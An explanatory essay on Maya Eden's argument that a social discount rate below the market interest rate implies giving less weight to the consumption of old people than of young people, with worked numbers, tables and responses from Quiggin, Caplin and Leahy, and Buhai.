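# Maya Eden's "The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate"

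## What is a social discount rate, and what did Eden ask about it?

In *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (2023), the economist Maya Eden shows that a society's choice of how heavily to discount the future is also a choice about how much to value the consumption of old people relative to that of young people alive at the same time. If a society discounts future consumption at less than the market interest rate and respects people's own choices about when in life to consume, it must, now or at some later date, value an extra dollar for an 80-year-old less than an extra dollar for a 20-year-old. The comparison is between young and old, not rich and poor, because in Eden's model people born in the same year all consume the same amount as one another at any given age.

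Discounting converts future amounts into present ones. Governments do it whenever a project costs money now and pays off later. Suppose a sea wall would prevent $100 of damage sixty years from now. At a discount rate of 6% a year, preventing that damage is worth $100 divided by 1.06 sixty times, or about $3 today. At 1.5% a year, it is worth about $41. A wall that costs $20 is therefore worth building at 1.5% but not at 6%. The social discount rate is the rate someone should use in this kind of calculation when judging on behalf of society.

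Eden connects that rate to the less-studied question of how policymakers should weigh the interests of different age groups. Covid-19 had made this question pressing because the virus was most dangerous to the old, while children and working-age adults bore much of the burden of containing it. Economists who studied that tradeoff mostly gave equal weight to the wellbeing of everyone alive, whatever their age. Eden claims that nobody can settle the age question and the discounting question independently. By her approximation, a society with a market interest rate of 6% and a social discount rate of 1.5% must prefer giving $6 to a 20-year-old over giving $100 to an 80-year-old.

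### Four rates and a formula

The argument involves four yearly rates, and it is easy to take one for another.

| Rate | Symbol | Meaning | Values in Eden's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social discount rate | r^s | How fast society discounts the consumption of people of a given age in the future against that of people of the same age today | 6% or 1.5% |
| Generational discount rate | ρ^s | How fast society discounts the lifetime utility of people born later | 4% or 0.1% |
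| Subjective discount rate | ρ | How fast a person discounts their own future utility | 4% |
| Market interest rate | r | The return at which people can save | 6% |

The rate r^s discounts dollars, while ρ^s discounts utility, the economist's measure of how well off a person is. Someone can hold that a life beginning in 2100 matters as much as one beginning today, which makes ρ^s zero, and still discount dollars that arrive in 2100, because the people who receive them will probably be richer and need them less. Many economists call ρ^s the social rate of pure time preference. It is an ethical choice, whereas the subjective rate and the market rate are facts about people and markets that economists can at least try to measure.

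A formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey's 1928 work on saving connects the two social rates. It applies when society adds up lifetime utilities and discounts those of later generations at ρ^s:

r^s ≈ ρ^s + γg

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If γ = 1, a person who consumes twice as much gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar; if γ = 2, they get a quarter as much. Suppose γ = 1 and consumption grows 2% a year. An extra dollar next year then does about 2% less good, even if future lives aren't discounted, because the people who receive it consume 2% more. Adding ρ^s to this 2% gives a social discount rate of about 6% if ρ^s = 4%, and about 2.1% if ρ^s = 0.1%.

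A formula of the same form, r ≈ ρ + γg, relates the market interest rate to people's own impatience, and Eden uses this one in the 2023 article. When growth is the same in both formulas, the γg terms cancel, so the market rate minus the social discount rate is roughly ρ − ρ^s. If people discount their own futures at 4% and society discounts later generations at 0.1%, the social discount rate is about 3.9 percentage points below the market rate.

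### Nordhaus and Stern

The 6% and the 1.5% come from a dispute over climate policy, where most of the costs come early and most of the benefits come decades or centuries later. William Nordhaus based his 6% on long-run estimates of the return to capital. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of the economics of climate change for the British government, started from equity between generations. Eden takes the 1.5% from his later lecture, *The Economics of Climate Change* (2008). Stern set ρ^s at 0.1%, only to account for the chance that humanity dies out. Ramsey had called any further discounting of later lives "ethically indefensible".

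Nordhaus (2007) objected that Stern's case for sharp and immediate emissions cuts depends on a near-zero ρ^s together with a specific utility function, and that it fails under assumptions consistent with observed interest and saving rates. The best policy does depend heavily on these assumptions. Schneider, Traeger and Winkler (2012), in *Trading off generations*, report two runs of Nordhaus's own climate-economy model. With his preferred values, γ = 2 and ρ^s = 1.5%, the best policy cuts emissions by 14% in 2010–2019 and taxes carbon at $35 a ton. With Stern's values, γ = 1 and ρ^s = 0.1%, the cut is 53% and the tax is $360 a ton.

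The number 1.5% is thus both Stern's social discount rate on consumption and Nordhaus's generational discount rate on utility. Stern's 1.5% also differs from the 2.1% worked out above. With his ρ^s and γ, a social discount rate of 1.5% requires consumption growth of about 1.4% a year. Eden's Nordhaus-style benchmark uses 4% for ρ^s, which is not Nordhaus's own value. She sets ρ^s equal to people's subjective rate, which, with γ = 1 and 2% growth, gives a market-like social discount rate of 6%.

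Markets also have more than one interest rate. The economist John Quiggin wrote in *Equity between overlapping generations* (2008) that low-risk bonds pay a real return close to the rate Stern proposed, while the average return on capital is far higher. Eden uses 6% for the comparison, and a lower rate would shrink the gap that her numbers depend on.

Partha Dasgupta and other economists have made a separate argument about discounting and inequality, which concerns γ. JW Mason summarized it in a comment on Quiggin's blog post *"Future generations" are already here* (2012): Stern's low rate requires that the value of extra income not fall too fast, and anyone who accepts that has a weaker reason to care about distribution today. This is because the same γ applies to a rich person now and to a person whom growth will make rich. With ρ^s at 0.1% and growth at 2%, raising γ from 1 to 3 raises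 the social discount rate from 2.1% to 6.1%, so a committed egalitarian could arrive at a rate near Nordhaus's while hardly discounting future lives. This argument links discounting to redistribution from rich to poor, whereas Eden's link depends on age and would hold even in a society where everyone of the same age consumed the same.

### Generations that overlap

Economists had debated the discount rate for decades without discussing age much, because of the models they used. The usual model has a single consumer who lives forever, and economists treat each date as a different generation. Consumption in 2080 is then a single number, not divided between 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds. In other models people die, but only one generation is alive at a time. Neither kind of model has people of different ages alive at the same date, so the discount rate cannot affect the old and the young differently.

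The single-consumer model also conflates people's patience within their own lives with society's patience across generations. A person who saves at 30 to spend at 70 reveals something about ρ, but nothing about how society should treat people born after the saver's death. Yet economists who fit the model to market interest rates, which reflect a great deal of saving for old age, use the fitted patience to weigh generations against each other. Schneider and colleagues make this criticism at length, citing evidence that people leave few bequests out of concern for their heirs' welfare. If this evidence is right, it removes the main reason for treating a chain of mortal generations as one immortal consumer.

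In an overlapping-generations model, people of different ages are alive at the same time, so a planner must decide at each date both how much the economy consumes in total and who consumes it. Calvo and Obstfeld (1988), in *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Finite Lifetimes*, showed that for a particular utilitarian measure of social welfare, the planner can make these decisions separately. The planner first chooses the path of total consumption, as in the single-consumer model, and then divides each date's total among those alive. A government with a rich enough set of lump-sum taxes and transfers can achieve this outcome through markets. In the working paper behind the article, *Optimal Time-Consistent Fiscal Policy with Uncertain Lifetimes* (1985), they noted that these transfers generally have to depend on age. Their own interest was in whether a government would stick to its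 plan as time passed.

Schneider and colleagues considered the implications for the climate debate. If people discount their own future utility at a positive rate ρ and the planner's ρ^s is close to zero, the best policy gives the young more consumption than the old at every date. Equal consumption across ages is best only when ρ^s equals ρ. They also found that a planner who can tax and subsidize wages and interest, but cannot treat people differently by age, cannot achieve the best outcome unless the market would have produced it without intervention. They doubted that voters would accept taxes and subsidies based on age itself.

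The tension between equal treatment of generations and equal treatment of ages had been described in print eleven years before Eden's article, and she credits both papers. She adds the magnitudes, which are very large for modest differences in rates, and a proof that does not rely on the utilitarian formula.

### Quiggin's argument

Quiggin used overlapping generations to attack the discounting of future utility itself. He sketched the argument in a blog post, *Discounting and impatience with overlapping generations* (2007), developed it in the 2008 working paper, and published it in the *Journal of Public Economic Theory* in 2012. Defenders of a positive ρ^s tend to pose the problem as one of current people against the unborn. Quiggin replies that no such line exists, because grandparents, parents and children are all alive together. A positive ρ^s marks down a child's whole life merely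 because it began later. At 3% a year, a person born 25 years before another counts about twice as much, and a grandparent counts about four times as much as a grandchild. (These weights apply to whole lifetimes, counted from birth, and not to the years anyone has left.)

His proof combines transfers within a year and transfers within a life. Moving one unit of utility from an old person to a young person in the same year leaves that year's total unchanged, so a utilitarian who counts everyone alive equally should be indifferent. Moving one unit from a person's old age to their youth leaves their lifetime total unchanged, and that person is indifferent. Alternating these moves can carry a unit of utility from any generation to any other without loss, so its value cannot depend on anyone's date of birth, and ρ^s must be zero.

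Eden answers that the result relies heavily on people not discounting their own futures. Suppose they discount at 4% a year. A planner who respects their plans must then give 4% less weight to what they enjoy for each year they age. To weigh what old and young people enjoy this year equally, the planner must offset this by giving people 4% more weight for each year earlier they were born, which is a ρ^s of 4%.

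This goes too far as a description of Quiggin's theorem. His model explicitly allows people to be impatient, and the conclusion that MacroBusiness quoted in *Policy under a zero social discount rate* (2012) holds "regardless of whether or not individuals display pure time preference". Quiggin measures utility after the person's own discounting, so the same dinner yields less utility at 80 than at 20, while Eden measures it before discounting. On Quiggin's measure, weighting everyone's utility equally means weighting their consumption unequally. He accepts this openly, writing that a transfer from the old to the young raises social welfare if they start with equal consumption. Eden had worded the point more carefully in a 2022 draft, where the conflict arises only if people have a positive rate of time preference. Quiggin and Eden agree on what ρ^s = 0 implies for the consumption of the old,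 but for Quiggin it follows from what people want over their own lives, whereas Eden treats it as a reason for unease.

### From the 2021 paper to the 2023 article

The paper first appeared in May 2021 as a discussion paper of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists. The Global Priorities Institute in Oxford published a version under the same title that September, Eden (2021). In that version, she assumed an economy that grows at a steady rate and proved an exact equality, 1 + r^s = (1 + r)μ. Here μ is the age weight for a gap of one year, which is the value to society of an extra dollar for one person divided by its value for someone a year younger. With a market rate of 6% and a social discount rate of 1.5%, μ is about 0.955. Compounded over the fifty years between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old, it becomes about 0.1, which means that society values ten cents for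 the younger person as much as a dollar for the older one. Eden then calibrated the equality with American data on spending by age, and concluded that a society maximizing the sum of utilities in each period should discount at a rate within a percentage point of the market rate.

The 2022 revision kept the equality but replaced that calibration with a growth model, in which a planner with ρ^s = 0.1% chooses both how much the economy saves and how much each person consumes. The planner immediately cuts consumption by more than half for people in their 80s and raises it by 40% for people in their 20s.

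In the version published in *Econometrica* in November 2023, Eden dropped the assumption of steady growth. She replaced the equality with a bound that holds along any growth path. The gap between the social discount rate and the market rate sets a ceiling on the age weight, averaged over the period in question. It is a ceiling because some people want to borrow more than lenders allow, and the market rate understates how much they prefer consumption now. Eden also dropped the calibration to spending data. The headline figure fell from ten cents on the dollar to six, mainly because she now compares people sixty years apart instead of fifty. Her use of the result changed more. In 2021 she offered views about fairness between age groups as a way to find the right discount rate, but in 2023 she leaves the rate open and says either choice has a drawback.

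## Why does a lower social discount rate put less weight on the old?

Eden derives the link between discounting and age from a short series of comparisons in a society with two generations and three periods. In period 0, generation A is old and generation B is young.

| | Period −1 | Period 0 | Period 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation A | young | old | |
| Generation B | | young | old |

Eden starts with a case in which everyone consumes the same amount in both periods of life. She then considers giving one person a little extra, and looks for an amount that society would judge equally good to give someone else.

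The social discount rate, r^s, is defined so that giving one extra unit of consumption to old person A in period 0 is just as good as giving 1 + r^s extra units to old person B in period 1. Both are old when they consume, so the comparison is between people of the same age who were born at different times.

There is also an indirect route from old A to old B, through B's youth. Let the age weight, M, be the extra consumption for young B in period 0 that is as good as one extra unit for old A in the same period. If M is ½, half a unit for young B does as much good as a whole unit for old A. Let the lifetime exchange rate, R, be the extra consumption in B's old age that is as good as one extra unit in B's youth. M units in B's youth are therefore as good as R × M units in B's old age.

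Now put the comparisons together. One unit for old A is as good as M units for young B, which are as good as R × M units for old B. But one unit for old A is also as good as 1 + r^s units for old B. The two amounts for old B must be equal:

1 + r^s = R × M

The derivation assumes that society's judgments are consistent with one another and that more consumption is better than less. It doesn't require society to add up utilities or hold any other particular view of welfare. For a given R, lowering r^s lowers M. If R is 2, for example, a society that treats the ages equally must have r^s = 100% per period, where a period is half a lifetime. A society with r^s = 0 must value old A's consumption at half of young B's.

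### Three demands that conflict

Many people would want a society to meet all of the following demands:

- Equal weight by age: an extra unit counts the same for the old as for the young, so M = 1.
- Equal weight by birthdate: an extra unit for an old person counts the same whichever generation that person belongs to, so r^s = 0.
- Nonpaternalism: society accepts B's own view of how to trade consumption in youth against consumption in old age. If B discounts the future, R is greater than 1.

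Equal weight by age (M = 1) and by birthdate (r^s = 0) together force R to be 1, so a planner who insists on both has to overrule B. If B would want at least 1.5 units in old age to make up for losing one unit in youth, the planner would still choose 1.1 units for B's old age over one unit for B's youth, even though B prefers the unit in youth and nobody else is affected. This violates the Pareto principle that society should prefer an option if someone prefers it and no one else objects.

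Giving up any one of the demands removes the conflict. The conflict also disappears if people don't discount their own futures, because their own choices then make R equal to 1.

In the example, setting r^s to zero expresses equal concern for all generations only because consumption never grows. In a growing economy, r^s is above zero even with equal concern. In that case, equal weight by age, nonpaternalism, and a social discount rate below the market rate cannot all hold. Buhai (2026) proves this in *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* for old and young people who are alike in the other respects that matter to the comparison.

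### Sixty years at 6% and 1.5%

If the social discount rate is 1.5%, $100 for an 80-year-old today is worth as much as $244 for an 80-year-old sixty years from now, because 1.015^60 is about 2.44. The person who will be 80 then is 20 today. At a market interest rate of 6%, $7.41 saved today grows to $244 over sixty years, so a 20-year-old who can save and borrow freely would accept $7.41 now in place of the $244. If society respects that choice, $100 for today's 80-year-old is worth as much as $7.41 for today's 20-year-old, and M is about 0.074.

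Eden gives this number as 0.06, which is where the comparison of $6 with $100 comes from. Her own formula, (1.015/1.06)^60, gives 0.074. The two differ because she approximates the ratio of 1.015 to 1.06 as one minus the difference between the rates. The ratio is 0.9575 and the approximation is 0.955, but after sixty years of compounding they become 0.074 and 0.063. So $6 for the 20-year-old is not quite enough to outweigh $100 for the 80-year-old, unless limits on borrowing push M down further. The correction hardly weakens her argument, since a ratio of 13 to 1 is about as hard to accept as one of 16 to 1.

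Even a small gap between the market rate and the social discount rate matters, because it compounds over the 60 years between a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old. With a market rate of 6% and a social discount rate of 5%, $100 for the 80-year-old is worth as much to society as $57 for the 20-year-old. The $57 falls to $32 at a social discount rate of 4%, and to $18 at 3%. The effect is smaller for people closer in age. At Stern's rate of 1.5%, $100 for a 50-year-old is worth about as much as $27 for a 20-year-old.

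### The general result

In the example with two generations, consumption is constant, and in the sixty-year calculation, people can borrow freely. Eden drops both assumptions in Propositions 2 to 4.

Write W(a, t) for the gain in social welfare from giving a little more consumption to a person aged a at time t, where t = 0 is today. This is that person's marginal social welfare weight. The discount rate, the age weight and the lifetime exchange rate are all ratios of such weights. Over sixty years:

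(1 + r^s)^60 = W(80, 0) / W(80, 60)

M = W(80, 0) / W(20, 0)

R = W(20, 0) / W(80, 60)

Multiplying M by R cancels W(20, 0) and leaves (1 + r^s)^60. This is Proposition 2 for a single sixty-year step. The full proposition covers any two ages and any number of steps, each with its own M and R, so over longer horizons it restricts only the average of the age weights.

Proposition 2 is an identity that holds for any smooth measure of social welfare, so it doesn't determine M. Someone who wants a low r^s and equal weight by age can have both by choosing a low R. Proposition 3 removes this option by tying R to the market.

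Suppose that a woman of 20 would give up a dollar today for less than the market pays on savings. Then she should save more, and she will keep saving until an extra dollar today is worth at least as much to her as what it would earn. Now suppose she values a dollar today at more than the market return. Then she should borrow, if a lender will let her. If she can both save and borrow, her own exchange rate between this year and next ends up equal to 1 + r. If she has reached her borrowing limit, it can stay higher. In both cases:

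(value of an extra dollar this year) / (value of an extra dollar next year) ≥ 1 + r

Multiplying sixty of these together shows that her exchange rate between ages 20 and 80 is at least (1 + r)^60. A nonpaternalistic society adopts her rate as its own, so R is also at least (1 + r)^60. The market rate doesn't have to be constant, because only its average over the period matters.

Proposition 4 combines the two results:

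M ≤ ((1 + r^s) / (1 + r))^60

The market rate sets a minimum for R and therefore a maximum for M. Binding borrowing limits, such as those on a student who expects to earn far more at 40, raise R and lower M further. Buhai writes R as the market return multiplied by a factor that equals 1 when no borrowing limit binds and exceeds 1 when one does. If the factor were 2 over these sixty years, the $7.41 would fall to about $3.70. Even a society that discounts at exactly the market rate would then give the 80-year-old half the weight of the 20-year-old.

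The inequality sets only an upper limit on M. If the social discount rate is above the market rate, that limit is above 1, which allows society to favor the old but doesn't require it to.

The proof requires only the rate at which people are willing to trade a little consumption at one age for a little at another, not a formula for utility. Their saving decisions give a lower limit on that rate. It doesn't matter whether they save because they are patient, because they expect to need care at 80, or because their enjoyment of consumption depends on what they are used to. They may also care about their grandchildren's consumption, so long as this doesn't change how they rank plans for their own. Society's welfare measure can be utilitarian, or it can give extra weight to people whose lives go badly. But the proof does assume that people choose well by their own standards and that society defers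 to them. There are reasons to doubt these assumptions, and also the 6%.

### How much less should the old consume?

The age weight M measures the value of one more dollar of consumption at a given age, at current consumption levels. It shows whether society should want to shift consumption toward the young or the old, but not how far. Finding the best division requires a utility function, so Eden uses the standard discounted-utilitarian model. In this model, people discount their own future utility at ρ, and the planner discounts the lifetime utilities of later generations at ρ^s. The planner can move consumption between ages at no cost and has no prior commitments to pensioners.

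In Proposition 1(a), Eden shows that the planner should choose total consumption at each date as if for a single immortal consumer with discount rate ρ^s, which is the separation that Calvo and Obstfeld had found. Proposition 1(b) gives the division of each date's total. The best ratio of consumption at an older age a′ to consumption at a younger age a is

((1 + ρ^s) / (1 + ρ))^((a′ − a)/γ)

Suppose an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old are alive today. The 20-year-old was born sixty years later, so the planner discounts their whole life for sixty more years at ρ^s. The 80-year-old's enjoyment today comes sixty years further into life, so the planner discounts it for sixty more years at ρ. The weight on the 80-year-old's enjoyment relative to the 20-year-old's is therefore ((1 + ρ^s)/(1 + ρ))^60. If ρ is larger than ρ^s, this weight is below one, and the planner moves consumption to the young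 until the last dollar does equal good at both ages. The larger γ is, the less consumption the planner moves.

Eden calculates the best ratio for 80-year-olds and 20-year-olds when ρ^s = 0:

| Subjective discount rate (ρ) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

At ρ = 4% and γ = 1, an 80-year-old should consume a tenth as much as a 20-year-old. If people don't discount their own futures (ρ = 0), equal consumption is best whatever γ is, so treating generations equally no longer conflicts with treating ages equally.

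The result in the 4% row depends heavily on γ. Eden cites published estimates that pair ρ = 4% with a γ of at most 0.5, between 1 and 2, and at least 10. The best consumption for an 80-year-old rises from 1% of a 20-year-old's when γ is 0.5 to 79% when γ is 10. However, the mild result in the last column is hard to reconcile with observed interest rates. By the formula r ≈ ρ + γg, a γ of 10 and a ρ of 4% imply a market rate of 24% when consumption grows 2% a year. Eden notes in a footnote that with γ at 10 or more and growth of 2%, any market rate up to 20% implies that ρ is zero or negative. Someone who believes γ is very high therefore has some reason to think that people hardly discount their own futures, which would remove the source of the conflict.

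A planner who cares equally about every generation leaves people poor in old age but rich in youth, through a kind of reverse state pension in which each generation receives money when young and pays when old. People who discount their own futures gain from this exchange. For example, someone who receives $100 at 20 and owes $100 at 80 could save the money at 6% and have about $3,300 by then. Quiggin had noted that, starting from constant consumption, such a transfer in every period raises the welfare of all generations. Eden adds that people who are already old when the policy starts are an exception, because they pay without having received anything. A planner with ρ^s = 0 accepts their loss because endlessly many later generations gain.

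Moving consumption from the old to the young benefits new generations only up to a point, as a simplified case shows. Suppose that people live for two periods and consume 100 units in each, that γ = 1, and that they give utility in old age half the weight of utility in youth. Moving 20 units from old to young in every period, so that people consume 120 and then 80, makes each new generation better off. The best split is about 133 and 67, which gives the old half as much as the young, in line with Proposition 1(b). At 150 and 50, people are still better off than with equal consumption, but they would prefer to consume less in youth and more in old age.

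Markets can produce the opposite pattern. In Schneider and colleagues' model of a market economy, older people consume more than younger people at any given date.

### Why economic growth doesn't help

A natural response is that society discounts future consumption largely because future people will be richer, and that this has nothing to do with favoring the young. The response is right about growth, but growth raises both interest rates equally. If everyone alive at a given date consumes the same amount, and that amount grows at g a year, then in the utilitarian model

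1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ

1 + r^s = (1 + ρ^s)(1 + g)^γ

Dividing the second line by the first cancels the growth term and leaves (1 + ρ^s)/(1 + ρ), so the gap between the rates stays at roughly ρ − ρ^s however fast the economy grows. With ρ = 4% and ρ^s = 0.1%, giving $100 to an 80-year-old is worth about as much as giving $10 to a 20-year-old.

Growth cancels out because it affects both steps of the chain. Someone who is 80 in sixty years will be richer than today's 80-year-old, so society has a reason to give that person's dollars less weight. But that person is 20 today and has the same reason to prefer money now, before becoming richer.

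The cancellation is exact only if old and young consume the same amount at each date. If they don't, M includes an extra factor, (consumption at 20 / consumption at 80)^γ. If 80-year-olds consume half as much as 20-year-olds and γ = 1, this factor doubles the weight on 80-year-olds, and the $10 becomes $20. Equal consumption seems a reasonable approximation for the United States. In a 2019 survey of household spending, Eden found no relationship between spending and age after adjusting for the type of household.

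## Which assumptions does the result depend on, and can they be given up?

The equation 1 + r^s = R × M holds for any consistent set of social judgments, so critics of Eden's argument have to challenge her additional assumptions. She takes R from people's own choices, uses a market rate of 6%, and treats people born in the same year as alike. Even with these assumptions, her conclusion is uncomfortable only for someone who wants to give old and young people equal weight.

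### Respecting people's own choices

In *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*, Caplin and Leahy (2023) argue that society should consider a person's point of view both at 20, when she decides how much to save, and at 80, when she lives with the result. In their model, people discount past pleasures as well as future ones, so at every age the present matters most. The market rate reflects only the views of people choosing now, because their later selves can't trade in today's markets. A government that gives those later selves any weight will discount at less than the market rate. They first made the argument in *The social discount rate* (2004), where they concluded that policymakers should be more patient than private citizens.

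Suppose that a woman's consumption is constant and that she discounts both past and future utility at 4% a year. At 20, she wants at least $10.50 at age 80 for giving up $1. At 80, she would rather have $1 now than have had an extra $10 at 20. If society gives these two views equal weight, the views cancel out and R is 1. This is the value that lets a society treat ages and birthdates equally in Eden's two-generation example.

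The argument requires people to discount the past. If the woman at 80 still ranks her options as she did at 20, society has only one ranking to respect. But at 80 she would then have to care more about a pleasure she had at 20 than about the same pleasure today, which Caplin and Leahy consider strange.

Even if they are right, the 20-year-old gives up consumption she wanted, and her older self cannot compensate her the way two generations can compensate each other while both are alive, because her two selves never coexist. Paternalism is easier to defend when people fail by their own standards, as some do when they plan to save but spend the money when the time comes. Caplin and Leahy point out that a project that locks money away can then benefit even the current self.

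Eden concedes that nonpaternalism is controversial, and that governments already subsidize retirement saving partly because they think people save too little. She replies that the discounting debate is about tradeoffs between generations, not about whether people save enough for themselves. This reply works against someone like Stern, who argues for a low rate for the sake of equity between generations, but less well against Caplin and Leahy, who have a separate reason for a low rate.

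A better reply to them is that the correction would have to be very large. With a social discount rate of 1.5%, equal weight for 80-year-olds and 20-year-olds requires R to be 2.44. People who save at 6% have an R of at least 33. Society would have to judge that a 20-year-old should give up a dollar for $2.44 at age 80, even though she would want at least $33. Believing that people save somewhat too little doesn't justify a correction of that size.

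### Which market rate?

Households in Eden's model save by buying one-period bonds and reinvesting the proceeds. The 6% rate she uses, however, is Nordhaus's estimate of the return to capital, which is risky. People who own shares expect to earn more than bondholders partly because shares can lose value, often when their owners most need the money. The extra return compensates them for this risk, so it doesn't measure how much they prefer consumption at 20 to consumption at 80. Eden noted in 2021 that economists disagree about the right long-run market rate, partly because few assets have very long maturities.

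Using a safe rate changes the result a great deal. Eden doesn't report the effect, but it follows from her inequality. At a market rate of 2% and a social discount rate of 1.5%, the ceiling on the age weight is (1.015/1.02)^60, or about 0.74. Giving $100 to an 80-year-old is then worth at most as much as giving $74 to a 20-year-old, instead of $7.41. If safe bonds pay only 1.5%, that maximum rises to $100 and the conflict disappears.

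Buhai requires the social rate and the market rate to apply to the same payoff, which seems right. The Ramsey formula behind Stern's 1.5% has no term for risk, so the return on safe bonds is a closer match than the 6%, even if public projects are risky too.

A stronger defense of Eden's conclusion is that $74 is only an upper bound. In the standard models that Caplin and Leahy survey, rich savers largely determine the market rate, while people who can't borrow value present consumption more than that rate suggests. In *Should We Take Everything from the Old to Give to the Young?*, Decker treats borrowing limits as a reason to distrust measured impatience, since a person may want money now only because nobody will lend to them. But Eden's argument doesn't depend on why people want money now, because a borrowing limit lowers the age weight regardless. A low bond rate therefore weakens what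 Eden can prove, but the true age weight could still be far below 0.74.

### Dying before 80

Everyone in Eden's model lives to the same age. In reality, some of today's 20-year-olds will die before 80, and this raises the ceiling unless they can buy annuities, which pay only those who survive.

Suppose that 60% of 20-year-olds live to 80, and that they save in ordinary bonds paying 6% and don't value what they leave behind. Each would accept $7.41 now in place of $244 at 80, paid only if they are still alive. Ten people would together accept $74.10 now in place of $244 for each of the six survivors, so each payment received is worth about $12 now, and the ceiling on the age weight rises from 0.074 to 0.12. In general, mortality divides the ceiling by the chance of survival. Fairly priced annuities would bring the ceiling back to 0.074, because they pay survivors more than bonds do. Caring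 about heirs would also lower it, because savers would then value the money they leave at death.

The next table applies both changes to a social discount rate of 1.5%. Each figure is the largest amount for a 20-year-old that could be worth as much to society as $100 for an 80-year-old.

| Market rate | Everyone lives to 80 | 60% live to 80, no annuities |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $7 | $12 |
| 4% | $23 | $39 |
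| 3% | $41 | $69 |
| 2% | $74 | $124 |

In the bottom right cell, the ceiling is above $100, so society can weigh the ages equally. Accounting for mortality alone barely changes the result at a rate of 6%, but combining it with a safe rate of 2% removes the conflict, at least for people who aren't short of credit.

Mortality may also be one reason people discount their futures. Fenichel, Kotchen and Addicott (2017), in *Even the Representative Agent Must Die*, derived utility discount rates from death rates and life expectancies in nearly every country, and found that they fall within the range macroeconomists and climate economists already use. If people discount old age because they may not live to see it, that is no reason to give less weight to those who reach it. Only the impatience that remains after allowing for death creates Eden's conflict. A 60% chance of surviving sixty years corresponds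 to an average risk of death of about 0.85% a year, so mortality would explain only part of her 4%.

### Do the old enjoy consumption less?

Eden's 2021 calibration was for a nonpaternalistic society that maximizes total utility in each year. If an extra dollar does equal good at every age, such a society should discount at the market rate, so she had to find out whether older people consume less and whether they benefit less from what they consume.

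Eden measured consumption using 21,570 American households from a 2019 spending survey, leaving out spending on education, gifts, insurance and pensions. Spending fell by about 0.3% with each year of age, but didn't fall at all after she adjusted for household type. With γ = 2, consuming 0.3% less makes an extra dollar worth 0.6% more. Using the ends of her confidence intervals, she put the social discount rate between 0.2 percentage points below the market rate and 0.6 points above it. Over sixty years, this range corresponds to an age weight between about 0.89 and 1.43.

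These intervals reflect sampling error in the spending data but not uncertainty about γ. Eden cites estimates of γ from 1 to 10. At 10, the range widens to between 1 percentage point below the market rate and 3 points above it. That is still narrower than the 4.5-point gap between Nordhaus's and Stern's discount rates.

Her evidence on enjoyment is more varied:

- Studies of happiness and age disagree. Many find a U shape with a low point around 40 or 50, which doesn't fit a steady rise or decline in the ability to enjoy consumption.
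- In a 2019 health survey of 31,997 American adults, people of different ages gave very similar answers about how often they had "little interest or pleasure in doing things".
- Older people spend more on medical care and about as much on food and housing, so their marginal dollar may do more good than a young person's.
- Sight and hearing decline with age, which could reduce enjoyment, but the decline is gradual.

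None of this evidence measures how much an extra dollar benefits someone. A person can enjoy life as much as ever and have little use for more money. But a social discount rate of 1.5% when the market rate is 6% would be justified only if the benefit of an extra dollar fell by about 4% with each year of age, so that at 80 it was 7% of what it had been at 20. Nothing in Eden's evidence suggests a decline that large.

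Eden points out that data on saving can't show whether people discount future utility. Someone who does makes the same choices as someone who is perfectly patient but expects to enjoy things less with age. In the second case, a planner who counted everyone's enjoyment equally would have no reason to object to giving the old less consumption, since that would maximize total enjoyment.

### Fairness over whole lives

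Perhaps giving people of different ages equal weight at each moment is the wrong standard. A rule that favored one race or sex would leave some people worse off for life, but everyone who lives long enough is young and then old. The philosopher Norman Daniels bases his lifespan account of justice on this difference, treating age groups as stages of a single life and asking how a prudent person would share resources among them. If people want to consume more in youth, a society that lets every generation do so treats all generations alike.

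This is probably the best defense of a low age weight, but people who are already old when the policy begins would get less in old age without having received more when young. A prudent person might also refuse to be so poor in old age merely because it comes later.

The defense also requires society to apply the policy steadily, which Eden's inequality doesn't guarantee. Eden shows that a society can discount at 1.5% over 120 years and still give all ages equal weight today. With a market rate of 6%, that society must regard 36 cents for a 20-year-old sixty years from now as better than $100 for an 80-year-old at that time. (Without her rounding, the figure is about 55 cents.) Those 80-year-olds are 20 today, so they would get no preference in youth and almost no weight in old age.

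Prioritarians also consider whole lives, and give extra weight to people whose lives go worse. Eden notes that this can bring the social discount rate up to the market rate without discounting later generations just for being later. In a growing economy, today's 80-year-olds have had poorer lives than today's 20-year-olds will have. The extra weight the 80-year-olds get for this can offset the discount that they themselves put on old age.

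However, the priority for the worse off has to be strong. With γ = 1, 2% growth and ρ^s = 0, the Ramsey formula gives a social discount rate of 2%. To reach 6%, the weight on a generation's utility must fall by 4% for each year later it is born, so someone with twice the lifetime consumption gets a quarter of the weight. If growth stopped, later generations would no longer be richer, so their utility would not get less weight and the conflict would return. Prioritarianism therefore reconciles equal treatment of ages with a zero generational discount rate, but not with a low discount rate on consumption such as Stern's 1.5%.

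### Differences within a generation

Real 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds differ in wealth, earnings and access to credit, and Buhai shows that the apparent preference for one age group can depend on which of its members are compared. He divides the social value of an extra dollar for a person by what the dollar is worth to that person (its private marginal value). This ratio measures how much society cares about a benefit to that person, whereas Eden's M compares the social value of dollars.

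In one example, a dollar for an old person has a social value of 6 and a private value of 2. The weight on that person's benefit is the first divided by the second, which is 3. For a young person who badly needs money, the values are 8 and 4, so the weight is 2. Society prefers to give this young person the dollar, yet puts more weight on each unit of benefit to the old person. For a young person who needs money less, the values are 4 and 1, so the weight is 4 and both rankings reverse.

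Buhai then calculated weights in a model economy calibrated mostly to American data, comparing people aged 25 to 34 with people aged 45 to 54 at the same middle level of earnings. He set the social discount rate to the market rate of 3.44%. Positive numbers favor the younger group, and 0.01 is a difference of about 1%.

| Comparison | Range of the difference in weights | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| People matched by age only | −0.040 to 0.151 | Unclear |
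| People matched by circumstances | −0.008 to −0.003 | Older group |
| Largest connected set containing both groups | 0.00004 to 0.00082 | Younger group |

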